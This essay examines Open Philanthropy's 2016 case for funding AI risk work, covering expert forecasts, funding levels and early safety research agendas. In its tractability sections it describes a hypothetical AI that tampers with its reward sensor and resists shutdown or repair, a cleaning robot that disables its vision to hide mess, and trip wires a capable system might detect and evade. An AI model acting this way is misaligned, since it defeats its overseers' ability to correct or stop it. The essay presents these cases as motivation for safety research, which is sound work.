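Müller and Bostrom (2016) conducted the survey in 2012 and 2013 and reported it in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*. They defined "high-level machine intelligence" as a machine that can carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical person. Respondents estimated the years by which such a machine would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of existing, assuming that science continued without major disruption. They also estimated the chance that its long-run effect on humanity would be "extremely bad", meaning an existential catastrophe. The table shows the median years and the average chance of catastrophe.

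| Group | Replies | 10% | 50% | 90% | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 | 2023 | 2048 | 2080 | 18% |
| Conferences on artificial general intelligence | 72 of 111 | 2022 | 2040 | 2065 | 24% |
| Greek AI association | 26 of 250 | 2020 | 2050 | 2093 | 6% |
| 100 most-cited living AI authors | 29 of 100 | 2024 | 2050 | 2070 | 8% |
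| All | 170 of 549 | 2022 | 2040 | 2075 | 18% |

Even the most-cited authors put the chance of catastrophe at 8%, though their estimate was much lower than that of people at the conferences on general AI. But they gave little support to Bostrom's suggestion that far more intelligent machines might quickly follow high-level machine intelligence. Their median estimate was a 5% chance of this within two years and a 50% chance within 30 years.

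Respondents could also answer "never", and Müller and Bostrom left those answers out of the averages. For the 90% date, 28 people answered "never". Counting those answers as later than any year would move the median from 2075 to about the 60th percentile of the years people gave. The 10% date would hardly change, because only two people answered "never" for it.

A larger problem is that the people who replied may not represent those who didn't. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a well-known critic of AI, refused and called the questionnaire biased. Müller and Bostrom then pressed 28 people who had not answered, and three replied. Two of the three were from the most-cited group and expected high-level machine intelligence sooner than that group's average, but two people are too few to show what the group's other 69 non-respondents thought. Müller and Bostrom said they wanted to measure perceptions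 and did not expect well-founded predictions.

### Transformative AI

In May 2016, Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, introduced a broader term, "transformative AI". Roughly, he meant AI that brings about a transition at least comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. He also gave a more detailed definition, which a technology can meet in any of three ways:

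- AI systems become capable of doing everything human scientists do, without human help, to develop another technology that people eventually credit as the main driver of such a transition.
- AI systems can perform, unaided and for roughly what human workers cost, the tasks that accounted in 2016 for most full-time jobs worldwide, for more than half of all wages, or for both.
- A technology centred on AI itself, such as surveillance or autonomous weapons, becomes advanced enough to be the main driver of such a transition.

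Karnofsky used the detailed definition for his forecast, and thought anything that met it would probably meet the rough one. A machine that could do most jobs would almost certainly count as transformative AI. One that could only read papers, form hypotheses and design experiments might also count, if it sped up science enough. Karnofsky expected transformative AI to be at least as likely as human-level intelligence within a given time, because there were more ways to reach it.

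The detailed definition is still hard to apply. The employment test is about what machines can do, so machines could pass it before companies replaced many workers. The other two refer to a transition, which people might recognise only decades later.

### How Karnofsky reached 10%

Karnofsky put the chance of transformative AI within 20 years at 10% or more. He considered Müller and Bostrom's survey the most useful one available and relied on the answers from the most-cited authors, whose dates for a 10% chance had a median of 2024 and a mean of 2034. But he gave the survey little weight, because he thought most respondents had answered off the cuff. People who were enthusiastic about AI might also be more likely to reply and to expect it early. On the other hand, respondents might not have allowed for the rapid growth in AI funding and staff, which would make their dates too late.

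Karnofsky gave even less weight to confident dismissals. Andrew Ng, a prominent AI researcher, had compared worrying about evil AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Karnofsky thought Ng might be right that some kinds of AI were centuries away, but could find no systematic argument for it. Trends in computing were little help either. Computers might already match some estimates of the brain's processing power, but even with more power, researchers would still need to work out how to write the software.

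Karnofsky's main evidence came from long discussions with Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Steinhardt, three researchers he knew as friends. They and three other early-career researchers listed the "core open problems" in AI, meaning kinds of reasoning that people can do and machines could not. Researchers would have to make many separate discoveries if each human skill needs its own method, but a few could be enough if a few general methods cover many skills. Karnofsky thought that both AI research and neuroscience were compatible with either possibility.

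Recent progress suggested that general methods might work on many kinds of problems. In a yearly test of image recognition, the best program's error rate fell from 28.2% in 2010 to 3.6% in 2015, compared with 5.1% for a trained person. Error rates on a standard speech test fell from about 24% in 2011 to about 8% in 2015. In March 2016 the program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, in four games out of five. Deep learning had contributed to all three advances. Karnofsky thought that with further work, and perhaps one to three more breakthroughs as general as deep learning, machines might outperform people in enough fields to be transformative.

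The advisers' list of open problems did not look especially long, and many of the problems might share solutions. None of them clearly required decades of trial and error. The combined views of the people working on the list implied at least a 10% chance of transformative AI within 20 years. Karnofsky acknowledged that they might have missed important problems, and that three young friends were not a representative sample. He had discussed his broad conclusions with a significant number of other researchers and saw few signs that they thought him clearly unreasonable. But those conversations were private, and he did not expect to convince readers who could not hear them.

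Karnofsky concluded that AI researchers had been too optimistic in at least one period before the mid-1970s, and he admitted that his team might well have believed them at the time. He had found little sign of the same mistake since then. He also accepted that such an extreme prediction needed strong support, but pointed out that two comparable transitions had occurred in about the last 10,000 years, one of them in the last 300.

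### What "robust" meant

Karnofsky's full estimate was at least 10% "with moderate robustness" and at least 1% "with high robustness". He called an estimate more robust the less he expected further investigation to change it. For instance, someone might estimate a 50% chance of heads for a coin they have tossed thousands of times, and a 50% chance of rain in a city they know nothing about. More tosses would hardly change the first estimate, but a weather report could change the second a great deal.

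Karnofsky was fairly confident that the most thorough possible investigation would lead to an estimate of at least 10% for the chance of transformative AI, and highly confident that the estimate would be at least 1%. He set no maximum. He also thought it would take at least six to twelve months of further work to bring his own estimate below 10%.

This was his answer to the charge of Pascal's Mugging, which he had made against some supporters of the Singularity Institute. He still thought it wrong to give a claim a high probability just because nobody could prove that the probability was low. But his team had investigated this claim, and he would have given a much lower figure if the open problems had been more numerous and varied, or if his advisers had given lower odds. He also thought he could tell a 10% chance from a smaller one. For example, he gave at most a 5% chance that meat grown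 from stem cells would compete with ordinary meat within 20 years.

It is a good answer on the arrival of transformative AI, but Karnofsky did not claim the same robustness for the chance that such AI would cause a catastrophe.

### Misuse, accidents and gradual harms

In a companion post, *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence: The Philanthropic Opportunity*, Karnofsky divided the risks into misuse, accidents and others. He expected the effects of AI to be good on the whole and did not think these risks applied to the systems of the time.

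The risk of misuse was that terrorists, authoritarian rulers or others seeking power might use AI to develop enormously powerful technology. The possible damage was "nearly limitless" and might be permanent. GiveWell had warned in 2015 that AI could run a country's military strategy, and that a rival that expected this might no longer trust nuclear deterrence. Amodei had suggested this might be among the most serious and least studied dangers. Staff thought misuse might be as important as loss of control, although MIRI and Bostrom's institute had given it much less attention.

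"Accident risk" was the new name for a broader version of the loss-of-control argument. A machine might do harm because its programmers had specified the wrong goal, or because it failed to detect a change in its circumstances. People might struggle to tell a harmful plan from a clever one, and a machine could pass every test and fail only in the real world. A race to deploy powerful systems could lead developers to neglect precautions. But Karnofsky's rough impression was that a catastrophic accident was not very likely, because he expected people to work to prevent it. Only certain kinds of transformative AI could cause one, and the people he consulted disagreed widely about the danger.

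The remaining risks came from the widespread use of AI, mainly through automation that could destroy jobs and increase inequality. Karnofsky ranked them lower because they would probably develop gradually, which would give people time to respond. They were also less likely to become a global catastrophe and somewhat less neglected.

The first of these reasons is weaker than it looks. One of Karnofsky's tests for transformative AI was whether it could do most of the world's jobs, and he warned that rapid progress would leave society less time to adapt to any of the risks. If such AI arrived suddenly, it might cause sudden mass unemployment. The lower ranking then depends mostly on severity, where his case was stronger because societies can recover from unemployment but not from extinction.

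### From a probability to a priority

Karnofsky argued that AI was an outlier in importance because its stakes were far higher than those of any American policy issue his team had considered, more than making up for a 10% chance of mattering within 20 years. He did not show the calculation, but invented numbers can illustrate it. Suppose a policy problem is certain to matter and has stakes of 100 units. An AI problem with a 10% chance of mattering needs stakes above 1,000 to be more important. If its stakes are 5,000, its expected value is 500, five times that of the policy problem. With a 1% chance, the more robust of Karnofsky's two minimums, its expected value would be 50, half that of the policy problem.

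The example also treats transformative AI as if it were the catastrophe. A fuller estimate would be:

expected harm = chance of transformative AI × chance that it causes a catastrophe × size of the catastrophe

If transformative AI leads to catastrophe one time in ten, the 500 in the example becomes 50 and the policy problem is again more important. Karnofsky gave no figure for the chance of catastrophe. He used the dates from Müller and Bostrom's survey but not its estimates of catastrophe.

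With stakes as large as human extinction, the missing figure matters less for the ranking. Multiplying Karnofsky's 10% by the 8% chance of catastrophe given by the most-cited authors, and assuming the catastrophe would kill all of the roughly 7.4 billion people alive in 2016, gives an expected toll of about 59 million deaths. If both chances are only 1%, the expected toll is still 740,000. For asteroids, it is about 1,800 over 20 years, based on the National Research Council's average of 91 deaths a year. The case that AI was important could therefore hold even with large errors in both probabilities, provided neither probability was vanishingly small.

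The value of a grant also depends on how much of the risk it removes, and Karnofsky put no number on that. If Open Philanthropy's funding prevented a thousandth of the 59 million expected deaths, it would save the equivalent of 59,000 lives, but if it prevented only a billionth, it would save less than a tenth of a life. GiveWell had warned in 2014 that one bad guess can ruin a long chain of calculation. Karnofsky had spent months on the chance of transformative AI, but the other factors could change the result just as much.

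He chose 20 years because philanthropy often takes decades to build up a field of research, so a problem that might arrive within that time was already urgent for a funder. Even if the chance of transformative AI by then were negligible, he would still have made AI a focus area, but a lower-priority one. He also compared AI with other developments that might transform the world, such as very cheap clean energy and major advances in biology. He thought that few of these, apart from pandemics, were much more likely than transformative AI within 20 years, and that rapid progress in AI might speed up almost any of them.

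### The forecast after ten years

The 20 years end in May 2036. By October 2026, half of that time had passed without a transition on the scale of the industrial revolution. Developers now use much the same general methods for language, programming and mathematics, as Karnofsky's advisers had thought possible.

Later forecasts use different definitions, which can greatly change the dates they give. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers. The researchers' combined answers gave a 50% chance that machines could outperform people at every task by 2047. A question about similar abilities, which asked when every occupation would be fully automated, gave a 50% date of 2116, 69 years later.

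*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) reported that most of its experts forecast much slower progress than the AI company leaders who warned of imminent superintelligence. The median expert still gave a 60% chance that by 2040 AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a set of famous mathematics problems that includes the Riemann hypothesis. Roughly half of the variation in the panel's forecasts came from disagreement between experts, and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty.

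None of these forecasts is directly about transformative AI. The survey questions were about machines that outperform people at every task or take over every occupation, while Karnofsky's employment test requires machines to do only the tasks behind most jobs or most wages. His definition also includes narrower systems that transform science or warfare. Helping to solve a prize problem is a much weaker requirement, and a machine could do it without changing the economy much.

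The researchers gave a 50% chance that AI would meet a harder standard than Karnofsky's employment test by 2047, so 10% by 2036 does not seem extravagant. Their other answer, 2116, supports that figure less, and neither date can be converted into a probability for 2036.

What happens by 2036 will not settle whether Karnofsky was right either. Suppose one person gave transformative AI a 10% chance of arriving by then and another gave it 1%. If it arrives, that is strong evidence for the higher figure, under which it was ten times as likely. If it doesn't, that favours the lower figure only slightly, because the chance of its not arriving was 99% under the lower figure and 90% under the higher.

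## Neglectedness: who else was working on AI risk

Staff judged how neglected a cause was mostly by listing its funders, organisations and budgets, and by asking what kind of work was missing.

For AI the lists were short. In August 2015 GiveWell named one large funder, Elon Musk, and five organisations.

| Organisation | Work | Yearly money |
|---|---|---|
| Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) | Mathematical research on making very intelligent machines safe | $1,237,557 in donations, 2014 |
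| Future of Humanity Institute, Oxford | Large questions about humanity's future, including AI | Budget of about $1 million, 2013 |
| Future of Life Institute, Boston | Threats to humanity's existence, with a focus on human-level AI | No figure (new) |
| Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, Cambridge | Threats that could lead to human extinction | No figure (new) |
| One Hundred Year Study on AI, Stanford | The effects of AI on how people live and work | No figure (new) |

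The two known budgets total about $2.2 million a year. This is a rough estimate of spending on AI risk, because it includes the Future of Humanity Institute's work on other risks and leaves out the three new organisations. It is less than a quarter of the roughly $10 million a year that Berger had found was being spent on geoengineering, which he also considered neglected.

MIRI was growing, though. It raised slightly less in 2014 than in 2013, but only because the 2013 total included a single donation of about $525,000. Excluding that gift, its donations probably rose by more than half.

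Some of the five organisations also shared supporters, so counting organisations makes the support for this work look broader than it was. Jaan Tallinn had co-founded both the Cambridge centre and the Future of Life Institute, and he was a major donor to MIRI. Musk was an adviser to the Cambridge centre, according to its announcement of his donation (CSER (2015)).

### The response to Musk's donation

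After Musk's gift of $10 million in January 2015, the Future of Life Institute invited researchers worldwide to apply for grants. Most of the money was for technical research, and the rest was for law, economics, ethics and policy. According to GiveWell's *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015), this was the first grant programme on AI risk that set out to fund mainstream academics.

The response surprised the organisers. *AI grant results* (Tegmark, 2015) reported about 300 applications for a total of about $100 million (GiveWell's summary gave "over 300" and "nearly $100 million"), and said that reviewers had invited roughly the strongest quarter to submit full proposals. In July the Future of Life Institute (2015) chose 37 teams and planned to give them about $7 million. About one applicant in eight therefore succeeded, and the planned awards came to roughly 7% of the amount requested.

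Musk's $10 million donation was also smaller in practice than it sounded. The institute could spend only $6 million in the first round and had to spread it evenly over three years. This added $2 million a year, which roughly doubled the known budgets in the table, whereas the full $10 million in a single year would have more than quintupled them.

Open Philanthropy's staff read the proposals and found more good ones than $6 million could pay for, but significantly fewer very strong ones than the institute's estimate had implied. Open Philanthropy then added $1,186,000, which was enough to fund every proposal that the review panel considered among the strongest. On that evidence, the shortage of money for strong proposals was a little over $1 million. This is a better measure of how neglected the field was than the $93 million that applicants did not get, because people ask for money whether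 or not their ideas are good, and the call was broad enough to cover autonomous weapons and unemployment.

This figure is probably too low, for reasons GiveWell also reported. Because of reviewers' comments, the institute advised finalists that proposals for less than $100,000 had a better chance. Several applicants told staff they were thinking of withdrawing because the application was long and the likely grant small. Those applicants stayed in, but some strong proposals from leading institutions dropped out between rounds. The winners also included little work on deep learning, then the most active part of the field.

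The grants were modest. Coefficient Giving's *April 2017 Update on Grant to the Future of Life Institute* (2017) gives an average budget of around $60,000 a year for many of the three-year projects, less than staff expected one graduate student to cost. Grants this small can show that some academics want to work on a subject, but not how many leading researchers would do so for a normal grant.

### From "unsure" to "highly neglected"

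In June 2014 Berger had seen very little philanthropic attention to AI. By March 2015 staff were "unsure of crowdedness" because of Musk's gift, though Karnofsky still called the field "relatively thin". In May 2016 Karnofsky called the cause "highly neglected".

The change came despite Musk's $10 million gift, which should have made the cause less neglected. Part of the explanation is that Musk had moved on to OpenAI, an AI research company that had started as a nonprofit in late 2015, and was now giving it his time and significant funding. Karnofsky knew of no other private funder of similar size. Some government agencies were interested but seemed to work under heavy constraints, and the individual donors he knew of gave less or cared about other aspects of the problem.

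Conn (2018), in *$2 Million Donated to Keep Artificial General Intelligence Beneficial and Robust*, reported that the Future of Life Institute had used Musk's money to make ten further grants. Other funders were also entering the field. In September 2016, *More Concern From Silicon Valley Donors About the Risks of Artificial Intelligence* listed the Leverhulme Trust, a British foundation, among the backers of a new centre under Stuart Russell at Berkeley.

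It is less obvious that Musk's move to OpenAI left AI risk more neglected, because Karnofsky wrote that OpenAI was making efforts to reduce the risks. OpenAI had announced $1 billion in commitments. If it had received all of that, spending 1% on safety would have matched Musk's whole gift to the Future of Life Institute. The nonprofit raised far less, under $45 million from Musk and over $90 million from other donors, according to OpenAI (2024). (Musk's contribution was $38 million, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit, sides with OpenAI in bitter feud* (2026).) One percent of about $135 million is $1.35 million. Nobody could have known in May 2016 how much OpenAI would raise, and Karnofsky did not estimate how much of its money would go to safety.

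His other reasons concerned the kind of work that was missing. The few organisations devoted to AI risk had few people with experience in mainstream AI research. He wanted leading AI researchers to take the main role in thinking about the risks, but thought their field gave them little incentive to. Open Philanthropy's staff had recently spoken to 25 AI researchers, about three-quarters of them tenure-track academics or senior people at private laboratories. Most seemed not to have spent much time on the risks.

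I would put more weight on this than on the budgets, since it is direct evidence about the people whose work Karnofsky wanted. <br>

Many strong academics applied to the Future of Life Institute as soon as it offered funding for work on AI risk. The incentive they had lacked was therefore at least partly money, which a foundation can supply.

Karnofsky saw another gap in policy work. He wanted institutions with policy expertise to work through different ways transformative AI might arrive, and how governments, companies and researchers should respond in each case. They would also work with AI researchers to identify early signs of which case was becoming more likely. He was especially interested in preventing misuse, and thought surveillance and drones might be good places to start. Musk's programme had done little to fill this gap. Only six of its 37 grants went to policy and strategy, and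 when Open Philanthropy's staff looked back in 2017, they doubted they would have funded any of the six directly.

In March 2015 Karnofsky wanted to know what would be left to fund after Musk's gift. In May 2016 he instead compared the work people were doing with the work they could usefully do, and dedicated technical research looked small beside the number of open technical problems. By that standard, a cause can become more neglected while its budget grows, if people find useful problems faster than they find researchers to work on them.

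The drawback is that neglectedness then depends on tractability. Someone who believes that early safety research is futile will see no useful work going undone, and so won't consider the field neglected, however small its budgets are.

### What counts as work on AI risk

Universities and companies were already spending heavily on AI in 2016. Karnofsky acknowledged this but excluded most of that spending from his assessment because it was not focused on reducing the risks. His judgment that the area was neglected depends heavily on that exclusion. If, to use invented numbers, the world spent $1 billion a year on AI research and 2% of it made systems more reliable in ways that also reduced the risk of a catastrophe, that 2% would be $20 million a year, about nine times the combined budgets of MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute.

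Some of the work he set aside was plausibly relevant. GiveWell's advisers had recommended research on programs that can detect when they are likely to be wrong, that people can understand, and that still work in unfamiliar conditions. A company that sells software for cars or hospitals has commercial reasons to want all of this. GiveWell treated the overlap between long-term and short-term problems as an advantage, since the research might be useful even if it did not help with advanced AI. But the overlap weakens the case that this work was neglected, because companies are more likely to pay for research that improves their current products.

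A narrow definition of AI safety research would include only work meant to keep much more capable future systems safe, leaving out useful work by people who never think about catastrophes. A broad definition would include too much. By 2017 Open Philanthropy's staff had become more worried about proposals that were nominally about safety but continued what the researchers would have done anyway.

A donor needs to know whether a project would happen without the donation, and the 2017 review gives some rough answers. Staff thought nine of the 37 projects were unlikely to have happened without the programme and were promising enough that Open Philanthropy might have funded them itself. Another eight grants went to people or organisations in the effective altruism community, which tries to find the most effective ways to do good, and staff thought they might well have done similar work anyway.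 Staff had not studied the projects in depth and had low confidence in these judgments. Still, the answers suggest that a lack of money was holding back some good work in 2015, though by no means all of it.

Karnofsky thought the case that AI risk was neglected was fairly strong but left "plenty of room for doubt". Several well-funded laboratories and many researchers had said they wanted to help reduce the risks. He wrote that they might pursue "essentially all relevant angles", which would make Open Philanthropy's plans unnecessary.

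### The field ten years later

US government agencies began to fund related work fairly soon. The National Science Foundation, which funds much of American academic research, put language similar to the Future of Life Institute's into one of its calls for proposals after Russell argued for it. DARPA, the American military's research agency, started a programme on AI that can explain its decisions. Coefficient Giving thought the programme might be connected with the interest in the institute's grants but had no specific evidence.

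The number of specialists has also grown. *AI safety field growth analysis 2025*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, estimates that the equivalent of about 1,100 people worked full-time on AI safety in 2025, up from about 400 in 2022. Technical staff grew from 300 to 600, and staff in other work, such as governance and advocacy, grew from 100 to 500. The fastest growth was therefore close to the policy gap that Karnofsky had described. These estimates are rough. One reader thought the post missed dozens of organisations, and some of the apparent growth may come from better counting. The total also depends on a judgment about which organisations focus on safety or contribute significantly to it.

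Single organisations now raise far more than the whole field had in 2014. FAR.AI, a safety research group founded in 2022, announced more than $30 million from several funders in *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support*. That is about 24 times what MIRI raised in 2014, although FAR.AI may spend it over several years.

Foundation spending is harder to add up. Coefficient Giving reportedly gave about $1 billion across all its causes in 2025, but some of its AI safety grants are not public, and the *AI safety funder bulletin* could not give their total. Not every funder is expanding. The bulletin describes one that received $10 million in 2023 and now appears to be spending the last of it.

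Karnofsky's doubt is hardest to test where it concerns the laboratories. OpenAI was worth $852 billion by May 2026, according to the Los Angeles Times, so it can afford a great deal of safety research, but its value does not show how much it spends on that research. The grants made by its nonprofit, which Fortune (2026) put at $7.6 million for 2024, are not a good measure either, because they leave out research by the company's own staff and may have nothing to do with safety. An accounting professor told Fortune that the nonprofit's tax forms were poorly suited to showing how far OpenAI's activities served its charitable mission.

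OpenAI also shows why a laboratory's stated intentions are weak evidence that it will cover the whole problem. A company that sells AI has commercial goals that a safety charity does not. Musk later sued OpenAI's leaders, claiming that they had turned a charity into a business to enrich themselves. A jury found in May 2026 that he had sued too late, which left open whether he was right.

Groups outside the leading AI laboratories have continued to find work to do. FAR.AI says its research revealed critical weaknesses even in AI systems that outperform people, and that the findings bear on how the leading laboratories should approach safety. This claim comes from a fundraising announcement, and donors can fund redundant work without knowing it, but it is some evidence that outside research is still useful.

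AI risk is no longer neglected by the test Berger used in 2014, which was roughly whether philanthropists gave a cause more than a few million dollars a year. It may still be neglected by Karnofsky's 2016 test, because AI has grown along with the effort to make it safe, and 1,100 people may be too few for the problems that remain.

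## Tractability: whether useful work could be done in advance

Karnofsky could call AI risk neglected only if useful work was going undone, and for a long time he doubted there was much to do. In May 2016 he wrote that tractability had been his biggest reservation about the cause. He had thought transformative AI might well be more than 100 years away, and that preparing for something so distant and poorly understood "could easily be futile". Even after changing his mind, he called the cause's importance "extremely high" but its tractability only "reasonable".

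### Reasons to wait

One reason for doubt was that AI methods might change so much between 2016 and the arrival of transformative AI that earlier safety research would be irrelevant. In the 1980s, for example, many AI programs were "expert systems", which applied rules that people had written by hand. A way to check those rules for dangerous gaps would have done little to make a neural network safe, because neural networks have no hand-written rules.

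Early research could also be unnecessary even if it was relevant. In August 2015 GiveWell wrote that the largest risks were probably at least a couple of decades away, and that other people might do the most important work once the danger was closer and easier to understand. If 100 people studied safety for ten years, they would do 1,000 person-years of work. A group of 10,000 that started when the danger became obvious could do the same amount in about five weeks, and would know what kind of machine it was dealing with.

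Daniel Dewey, who ran Open Philanthropy's work on AI, had heard another version of this from researchers. In *Potential Risks from Advanced AI*, Dewey (2017) told an audience of effective altruists that some researchers thought getting AI to do what people want was so closely tied to making it useful that developers would solve both problems together. Others saw many problems that nobody knew how to approach, and thought the work was already overdue. Most were somewhere in between.

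GiveWell's replies in 2015 mainly addressed the risk that early work would prove redundant. Some dangers might arrive sooner than expected, and the world might need a mature research effort years before advanced AI existed. The 10,000 latecomers in the example would need training, supervisors and some agreement about which problems matter, and five weeks is too short to provide these. The overlap with nearer-term problems, such as surveillance and autonomous weapons, was another reason to start early.

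These replies suggest that early work is worthwhile only if some of its results still apply to later AI. Researchers who spend ten years on the wrong kind of machine may be no better prepared than newcomers. Karnofsky therefore still needed to answer the first objection, that future AI would be too different for early work to apply.

### Why Karnofsky changed his mind

His first answer relied on his estimate that transformative AI had at least a 10% chance of arriving within 20 years. If it arrived that soon, its developers would be more likely to use methods resembling those of 2016. Suppose, for illustration, that safety research has a 30% chance of being relevant if transformative AI arrives within 20 years and a 1% chance if it arrives later. With a 10% chance of early arrival, the overall chance of relevance is 0.1 × 30% + 0.9 × 1%, or 3.9%. About three-quarters of that comes from the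 early scenario.

A funder who accepts this reasoning should choose research that would be useful in the early scenario, even if they think that scenario is unlikely. Open Philanthropy did so, and by 2017, according to Dewey, a major test for its grants was whether the work would be useful if artificial general intelligence arrived within about 20 years.

The drawback was that a single forecast supported two of the three criteria, although GiveWell had preferred to rely on unrelated lines of analysis. If the chance of early arrival in the example were 1% instead of 10%, the chance of relevance would drop from 3.9% to about 1.3%, and the cause would also be less important.

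Karnofsky's second answer was that a substantial amount of work was worth doing regardless of when transformative AI arrived. He came to believe this after more conversations about open technical problems. He had also worried that nobody could say anything meaningful about the future course of technology, but he gradually became less pessimistic, partly through reading in his own time. Outsiders could not check the conversations or the reading, so they had to judge this answer by the technical problems themselves.

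### The technical problems

In 2015 Dario Amodei and Jacob Steinhardt suggested several areas of research to GiveWell, and Karnofsky's list of May 2016 included most of them. One was value learning. Programmers may be unable to write down everything people care about, but a machine might infer it. In inverse reinforcement learning, a program observes someone's behaviour and works out what goal would explain it. If a driver always slows down near a school, for example, the program might infer that the driver cares about children's safety as well as arriving on time.

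Dewey explained that this mattered because it is easy to give a machine a goal it can measure, such as a bank balance, but most of what people value is harder to measure. He wanted systems that would learn more about a person's goals by interacting with them, and would act cautiously when unsure. Inferring goals is difficult because people's behaviour is imperfect evidence of their values. For example, a driver who speeds past a school when late for work does not necessarily think punctuality matters more than a child's life.

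Another area was robustness to changed conditions. In an interview in *Transcript* (Conn, 2016), Amodei described speech recognisers he had worked with. After training on clear recordings of Americans without strong accents, they performed very well on similar recordings but terribly on accented speech or against background noise. A related problem is calibration, which means matching confidence to accuracy. If a well-calibrated system assigns each of 100 answers a 90% chance of being right, about 90 of them should be right. A system that can detect when it is likely to be wrong can request help from a person.

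The advisers also wanted people to be able to understand how a system reached its conclusions. Karnofsky's 2012 case for safe "tools" had relied on people being able to do this. The difficulty of doing so weakened his case, but it was also a research problem he could fund.

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a system has a certain property. In its call for proposals, the Future of Life Institute had distinguished this from "validity", which concerns whether engineers built the right system, not just whether they built it right. For instance, a proof that a robot will never exceed a certain speed does not show that the speed is safe. In 2012, Karnofsky had raised a similar worry about proofs of Friendliness.

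Karnofsky described one problem in more detail for readers without a technical background. DeepMind had built a program that learned to play Atari games by reinforcement learning, with the game score as its reward. The program learned which controller inputs would raise the score. A far more capable system that could act outside the game could instead alter the sensor that reports the reward so that the sensor always showed the maximum. It could then stop people from shutting the system down or repairing the sensor.

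This would correctly solve the problem as the designers had stated it, because they had told the system to maximise the signal. The system might also pass its tests, since it could find this solution only after becoming sophisticated and learning a great deal about the real world. Researchers would have to design a system that pursues a goal it can observe only indirectly, rather than the signal that represents it.

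In 2015 GiveWell had treated this kind of behaviour as possibly harmless. Karnofsky's version is dangerous because the machine also tries to keep the reward high, which gives it a reason to resist anyone who might lower it. Whether a system would plan ahead in this way depends on its design, so researchers can study this before anyone builds such a machine.

### *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) came out in June, a month after the decision, and supplied much of the technical detail that Karnofsky had left out. Its six authors worked at Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley. They sorted accidents by where the design went wrong. Designers might choose the wrong objective, or know the right one but find it impractical to check often whether the system was meeting it. A system with the right objective might also cause harm while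 it was still learning, or because its training had not prepared it for new conditions.

They illustrated five problems with an imaginary robot that cleans offices, and proposed experiments that researchers could start straight away.

| Problem | What the robot might do | A possible experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Negative side effects | Knock over a vase because this lets it clean faster | Have an agent move a block past randomly placed vases without telling it to avoid them |
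| Reward hacking | Switch off its vision so that it sees no mess | Put agents in simulated worlds where they can distort their own perception |
| Scalable oversight | Throw away someone's phone because it cannot ask about every object | Show an agent its reward on only 10% of its attempts |
| Safe exploration | Put a wet mop in an electrical outlet | Build varied worlds with dangers that a careful agent could predict |
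| Distributional shift | Use methods from an office on a factory floor, where they are dangerous | Train a speech system to recognise when noise or accents make it unreliable |

The researchers had proposals for preventing side effects, but these still had problems. A robot penalised for any change to a room's original state will also try to stop other people from changing it. Designers could instead compare the room with how it would have looked if the robot had done nothing, but "doing nothing" is hard to define, since a robot that suddenly does nothing while carrying a heavy box may cause an accident.

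Designers could also penalise influence, so that the robot avoids situations in which it could easily do damage. Amodei and colleagues considered a standard measure of how precisely an agent can control its environment. By this measure, a button that cuts off power to a million homes counts for very little, because the agent can only press it or not press it. A robot penalised for its influence might also break a vase so that it could not break it later. The problem was precise enough for researchers to work on, but none of these solutions was ready.

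One suggestion in "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" for dealing with reward hacking was to plant weaknesses that a well-behaved system would leave alone, and to stop the system if it exploited them. The paper called these "trip wires", much like the "tripwires" that Jaan Tallinn had discussed with Karnofsky in 2011. It warned that a capable system might recognise the trap and do harm in less obvious ways.

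One objection was that future AI systems might be too different from current ones for early safety work to help. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" answered it by looking for causes of accidents that many systems share. For example, a designer might reward a robot for using cleaning supplies, because robots that clean more use more of them, and then find it pouring bleach down the drain. This is an example of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure becomes unreliable once people treat it as a target. Any system that pursues a measurable stand-in for a goal might have this problem, even if it is very different from the systems of 2016.

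Amodei had read Bostrom and Yudkowsky and found them thought-provoking, but he told Conn in their interview that researchers should, for now, stick to the kinds of system that people were building. Olah (2016), in *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion*, described the five problems as minor at the time but important for future systems. OpenAI's *Concrete AI safety problems* (2016) reported that people were already building some of the problems into Gym, its collection of test environments. MIRI, whose own research was more mathematical and philosophical, called the paper's agenda "very promising" in its newsletter.

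Karnofsky (2016) recommended the paper *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, in a blog post of the same title, to anyone who wanted a sense of how tractable the cause was. He disclosed that four of its authors were friends and technical advisers of Open Philanthropy. The paper was therefore not independent confirmation of the advice he had already received, but it let outsiders examine that advice, which they could not do with private conversations.

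The experiments could show that researchers were able to study these problems, but were much less able to show that the solutions would keep working as AI advanced. A method that teaches an agent to avoid vases in a simulated room may do nothing to restrain a far more capable machine.

### Building a field

Karnofsky also argued that even if the early research proved useless, it could increase the number of people with technical skills who were thinking about the risks. He believed foundations were especially good at giving steady support to young fields, and Open Philanthropy was taking the same approach to immigration and macroeconomic policy.

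Dewey thought transformative AI was much more likely to turn out well if specialists had already spent years working together and criticising each other's ideas than if it came as a surprise and few people had spent their careers preparing for it. Because Open Philanthropy couldn't test which grants had helped, it planned to track the growth of the field instead. Dewey admitted that growth might not be the right goal, but staff could at least measure it.

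This argument is too broad on its own, because a funder can pay students to work on almost any problem, even perpetual motion. If training them counts as success, hardly any cause will look intractable. The argument works only if the students learn something they can use later and would not have learned anyway. Karnofsky partly recognised this when he wrote that field-building would work best if people did "good and plausibly useful work". He also thought it would be difficult to build a community without concrete technical problems, so even field-building, his fallback, depended on finding some.

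Luke Muehlhauser, who had by then left MIRI for Open Philanthropy, looked for evidence in the history of other fields. His *Some Case Studies in Early Field Growth* (2017) found that the obvious methods, such as paying for workshops, fellowships and professorships, often work. He examined bioethics most thoroughly. The Kennedy Institute of Ethics opened in 1971 with money from the Kennedy Foundation, and within three years it had 20 full-time scholars and 55 graduate students. When government commissions and courts took up medical ethics in the 1970s and 1980s, bioethicists were ready to advise them and had a lasting influence on the law.

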